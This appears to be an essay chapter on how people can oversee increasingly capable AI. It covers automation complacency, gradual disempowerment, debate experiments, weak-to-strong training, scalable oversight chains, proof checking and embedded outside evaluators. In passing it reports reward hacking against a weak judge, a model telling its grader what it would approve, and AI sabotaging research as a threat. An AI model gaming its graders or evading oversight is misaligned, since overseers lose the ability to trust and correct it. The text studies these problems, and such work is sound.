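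### Why a better system gets less checking

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) asked who should make a decision when a principal has both a human agent and an AI system. In their model, the AI's choices suit the principal better than the human's, but she also needs the human to find out what the options are worth. That takes effort, and he won't make it if it is unlikely to affect the decision.

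Suppose an AI system recommends whether a bank should grant each loan, and a loan officer can check the case himself before the bank decides. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is useful only when the AI is wrong, so the officer gains less from checking as the AI improves. If each further check also takes him steadily more effort, the share of cases he checks will be proportional to the AI's error rate. In the table below, that share is twice the error rate.

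| Cases the AI gets right | Cases the officer checks | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 75% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 92% |
| 95% | 10% | 95.5% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the bank's decisions get worse, because the officer checks so much less that the AI's improvement doesn't make up for it. The bank gains overall only once the AI is right more than 90% of the time. The officer's choice is reasonable for him, since it saves him a lot of effort, but the mistakes hurt the bank.

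Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that a principal who needs the human's effort is more likely to give him the final decision, even though the AI's choices suit her better. She may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or choose a biased one. If the AI tends to recommend what the human dislikes, he has more to gain from investigating. Choosing a worse AI to motivate the human seems perverse, and a bank whose AI was right 99% of the time would do better to go without his effort.

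*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications with help from AI. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and more often took the recommended candidate. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

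A person who stops checking may also lose the ability to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without the AI was 22.4%. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, the clinics could still switch the AI off, but their doctors would then find adenomas in fewer patients than they did before it was introduced.

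### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an order. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on that paper and later on *Who's in Charge?*

The argument starts from three reasons institutions serve people: voters can remove governments, customers can shop elsewhere, and institutions need people to do the work. A state that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and a company that keeps its staff may lose business to one that doesn't. The state then collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to listen to its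 citizens. Companies that need few people can use their wealth to influence the law, and AI-made books, films and news can influence what people think of the change.

Every manager in this story might get exactly what he asked for from an obedient machine. A palace servant was dangerous when his master couldn't do without him, but here the danger is that the machines make the masters dispensable. That could happen even if each system's goals perfectly matched those of the person who gives it orders, because those people are competing with one another.

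Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, and their human members leave the value judgements to the assistants, important work may stop reflecting anyone's values while people still hold all the jobs.

Being needed has never guaranteed influence, as Weber noted of slaves. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of influence in many democracies, because they vote and the law protects them. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old, and nobody knows how well the law would protect a population in which almost no one was needed.

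Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities of the machines. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks with easily verified results and how well it does open-ended ones. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

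If they are right, people have time to decide which roles to keep. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's work to leading a quarter of it in six months, but an AI company is unusually willing to reorganise itself around AI, and much of its work is code that a computer can test. A hospital or a court will probably change more slowly.

A slower pace doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, since their scenario is gradual and depends on the same human choices. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan show where people could intervene, but a manager who expects competitors to automate may not feel free to wait. A law could bind everyone at once, for example by requiring a human judge to decide every criminal case. That would keep formal authority with people for as long as the law lasted. But the judge could still sign whatever the system drafted, and she would have less reason to read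 the drafts as they improved.

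## Checking an adviser more capable than oneself

A judge who has to sign an AI system's drafts could ask a second system to look for mistakes in them, and decide after hearing both. Rulers used the same method when they set rival offices against each other. But a judge who can't follow the first system's reasoning may not be able to follow the second system's criticism of it either.

### A game for two advisers

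In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that a person judging two more capable advisers may not need to follow everything they say, as long as each adviser has a reason to expose the other. They proposed training AI systems to play a game in which two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Each system tries only to win. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

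In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each system picks the one objection it expects to be strongest, so the traveller never sees a full list of arguments about every destination. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that would change her mind.

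Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 26 up to 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her split the total, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. He knows that 11 is one too many, so he makes her split that range as well. Each challenge halves the range, and after at most seven she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and that 91 is 7 × 13. For the primes up to a billion, Bob would need about 30 challenges.

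Computer scientists distinguish problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time from problems whose solutions it can check in a reasonable time. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a computer with the same time limit can judge a class of problems that most researchers think is much larger than either. They offered this only as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and AI systems don't play perfectly. The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they left to experiment. Alice's lie about the primes fails because it must include a specific false claim, but a dispute about whether a company is well run is harder to break into specific claims.

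### Judges who could not read the story

Language models in 2018 could not argue well enough to test debate in words, so Irving and colleagues had two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only those pixels. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Six years later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about difficult comprehension questions on science-fiction stories. Each question had two possible answers. The judges could not read the stories, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

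| How the judge decided | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 48% | 60% |
| After questioning one adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| After a debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. Judges of debates became more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the change, but judges who heard from a single adviser became less accurate.

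Like Crawford and Sobel's landowner with her biased steward, these judges lacked information rather than intelligence, but unlike her they had verified quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges on nine kinds of task. When only the debaters could read a text, debate again helped most judges, though they did better still when they read the text themselves. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better without it.

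Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but the adviser was easy to beat because the researchers made it defend the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser could choose its own answer, the judges believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

### When a critic helps

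Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. In their experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They tried five pairings of strong and weak models. In three of them, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower when it heard from the critic as well as the solver.

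In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, much as a loan officer checks fewer cases when the bank's AI improves. It treated the critic's objection as evidence in itself. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a company could easily run the same test on its own models before relying on a critic.

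Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology, choosing participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while hearing a single adviser made no significant difference. But the judges were still unreliable after a debate, since guessing between the two statements they were given would have scored about 50%. Panels that took a weighted vote did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

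The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that companies should be wary of leaving the judging entirely to weaker models.

Their finding about single advisers fits with *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which reports that when people were unsure of an answer, AI models persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. The models had less success with a falsehood when someone was already confident of the truth. This gives little protection to a principal, who usually consults an adviser because she isn't confident. Moreover, about half of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

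Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, but until recently researchers had mostly tested it on systems already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get more favourable verdicts while its answers got worse. When the researchers also trained a critic to find faults, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best score was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the rewards came from a program with access to the right answers.

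Two percentage points is a small gain. It matters more that the model's accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. The researchers also had to limit the critic to 150 words to keep the contest fair, which could prevent it from explaining a complicated fault.

These results are a long way from showing that a system trained by debate is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before trusting such a system to do AI research without sabotaging it. The system must have become good at debating, and this skill must make it mostly honest. It must stay about as honest while it works, and the work must tolerate some errors. The experiments bear mainly on the link between winning and honesty, and only for questions whose answers the researchers already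 knew.

### A pupil that outdoes its teacher

A principal could also train a more capable system on her own imperfect judgements and hope that it learns what she was trying to teach. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI by putting a model about as capable as GPT-2 in the principal's place. They had it answer a set of questions, then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on its answers, including the wrong ones.

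The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between the weak and strong models the training recovered. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4, the strong model, typically recovered about half. When the researchers also rewarded it for sticking to its own confident answers, it recovered nearly 80%. It recovered much less when it had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

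A pupil can outdo its teacher here because it already knows a great deal. It uses the teacher's labels mostly to identify the task, and scattered mistakes in them are harder to learn than the task itself. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the teacher must still be fairly good and have a realistic idea of when it might be wrong. Too much training on the teacher's labels also makes the pupil learn the teacher's mistakes.

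GPT-4 had no apparent reason to mislead the weak model. A system that did have a reason could work out what its supervisor believed and give her the answers she would approve, as the late version of o3 did with its grader. Wherever she was wrong, her labels would reward that system over an honest one. Burns and colleagues could measure their success only because they had the correct answers, which a principal whose AI system knew more than she did would not have.

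### Crossing a large gap in small steps

Someone who needs to check a much more capable system might do better to work up to it in steps. She could check a system slightly more capable than herself, use it to check a more capable one, and continue from there. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would work, using four games in which one AI model had to see through or contain another. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to win about one game in eleven.

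When the last system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the best game, a form of debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three. All four rates fell further as the last system grew stronger. One difficulty is that every step in the chain has to work. If each of five checks had a 90% chance of success, the chain would succeed only 59% of the time.

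The games were simple and the models are now old, so the direction of the result is more informative than the percentages. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Proofs and research reports

For some work, the checker can be far less capable than whoever did it. Someone using the AI model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

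Long proofs take more effort to check, but a computer can do the checking if someone writes the proof in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no insight into why the proof works. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. The agents also exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

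Proof checking is the best answer so far to Wiener's worry about a servant whose work his master can't follow. A proof that passes a sound checker is valid whether or not its author was loyal. A Greek philosopher who hated his owner could have refused to write a proof, but he could not have gotten a false one past the checker.

The owner still has to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Otherwise she will have a valid proof of the wrong theorem, the same problem as in the monkey's paw. A proof checker also checks only the logic. A committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the strong nuclear force, but added that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026 report).

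Most of what people ask advisers for can't be checked against formal rules. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Measured against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a customer who relied on the index would have missed this difference.

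In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. A reader can't tell that a report has left out its most important finding unless she could have recognised that finding herself. Epoch's staff could notice these failures because they were still better at their jobs than the models. Hand grading will become less reliable as the models catch up, and the models can't simply take over the grading, because they preferred their own output to better human work.

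### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't run many of these tests on the strongest models, because their developers hold the models and most of the evidence about how they behave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company instead began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees in October 2026.

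Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

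METR has been willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and its redactions leave readers to take METR's word for much of the assessment of how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Better access can bring outsiders' knowledge closer to the company's, but it can't give them answers the company doesn't have.

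OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all outside groups. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI released the model before the assessment was published.

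Access is also of little use to evaluators who don't know what to look for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. But the law prevents a bank from removing its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Companies including Anthropic have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. If METR found a dangerous fault, it could publish a warning, but Anthropic would decide whether to retrain or withdraw the model, and could be sure of doing so only if the model was corrigible.
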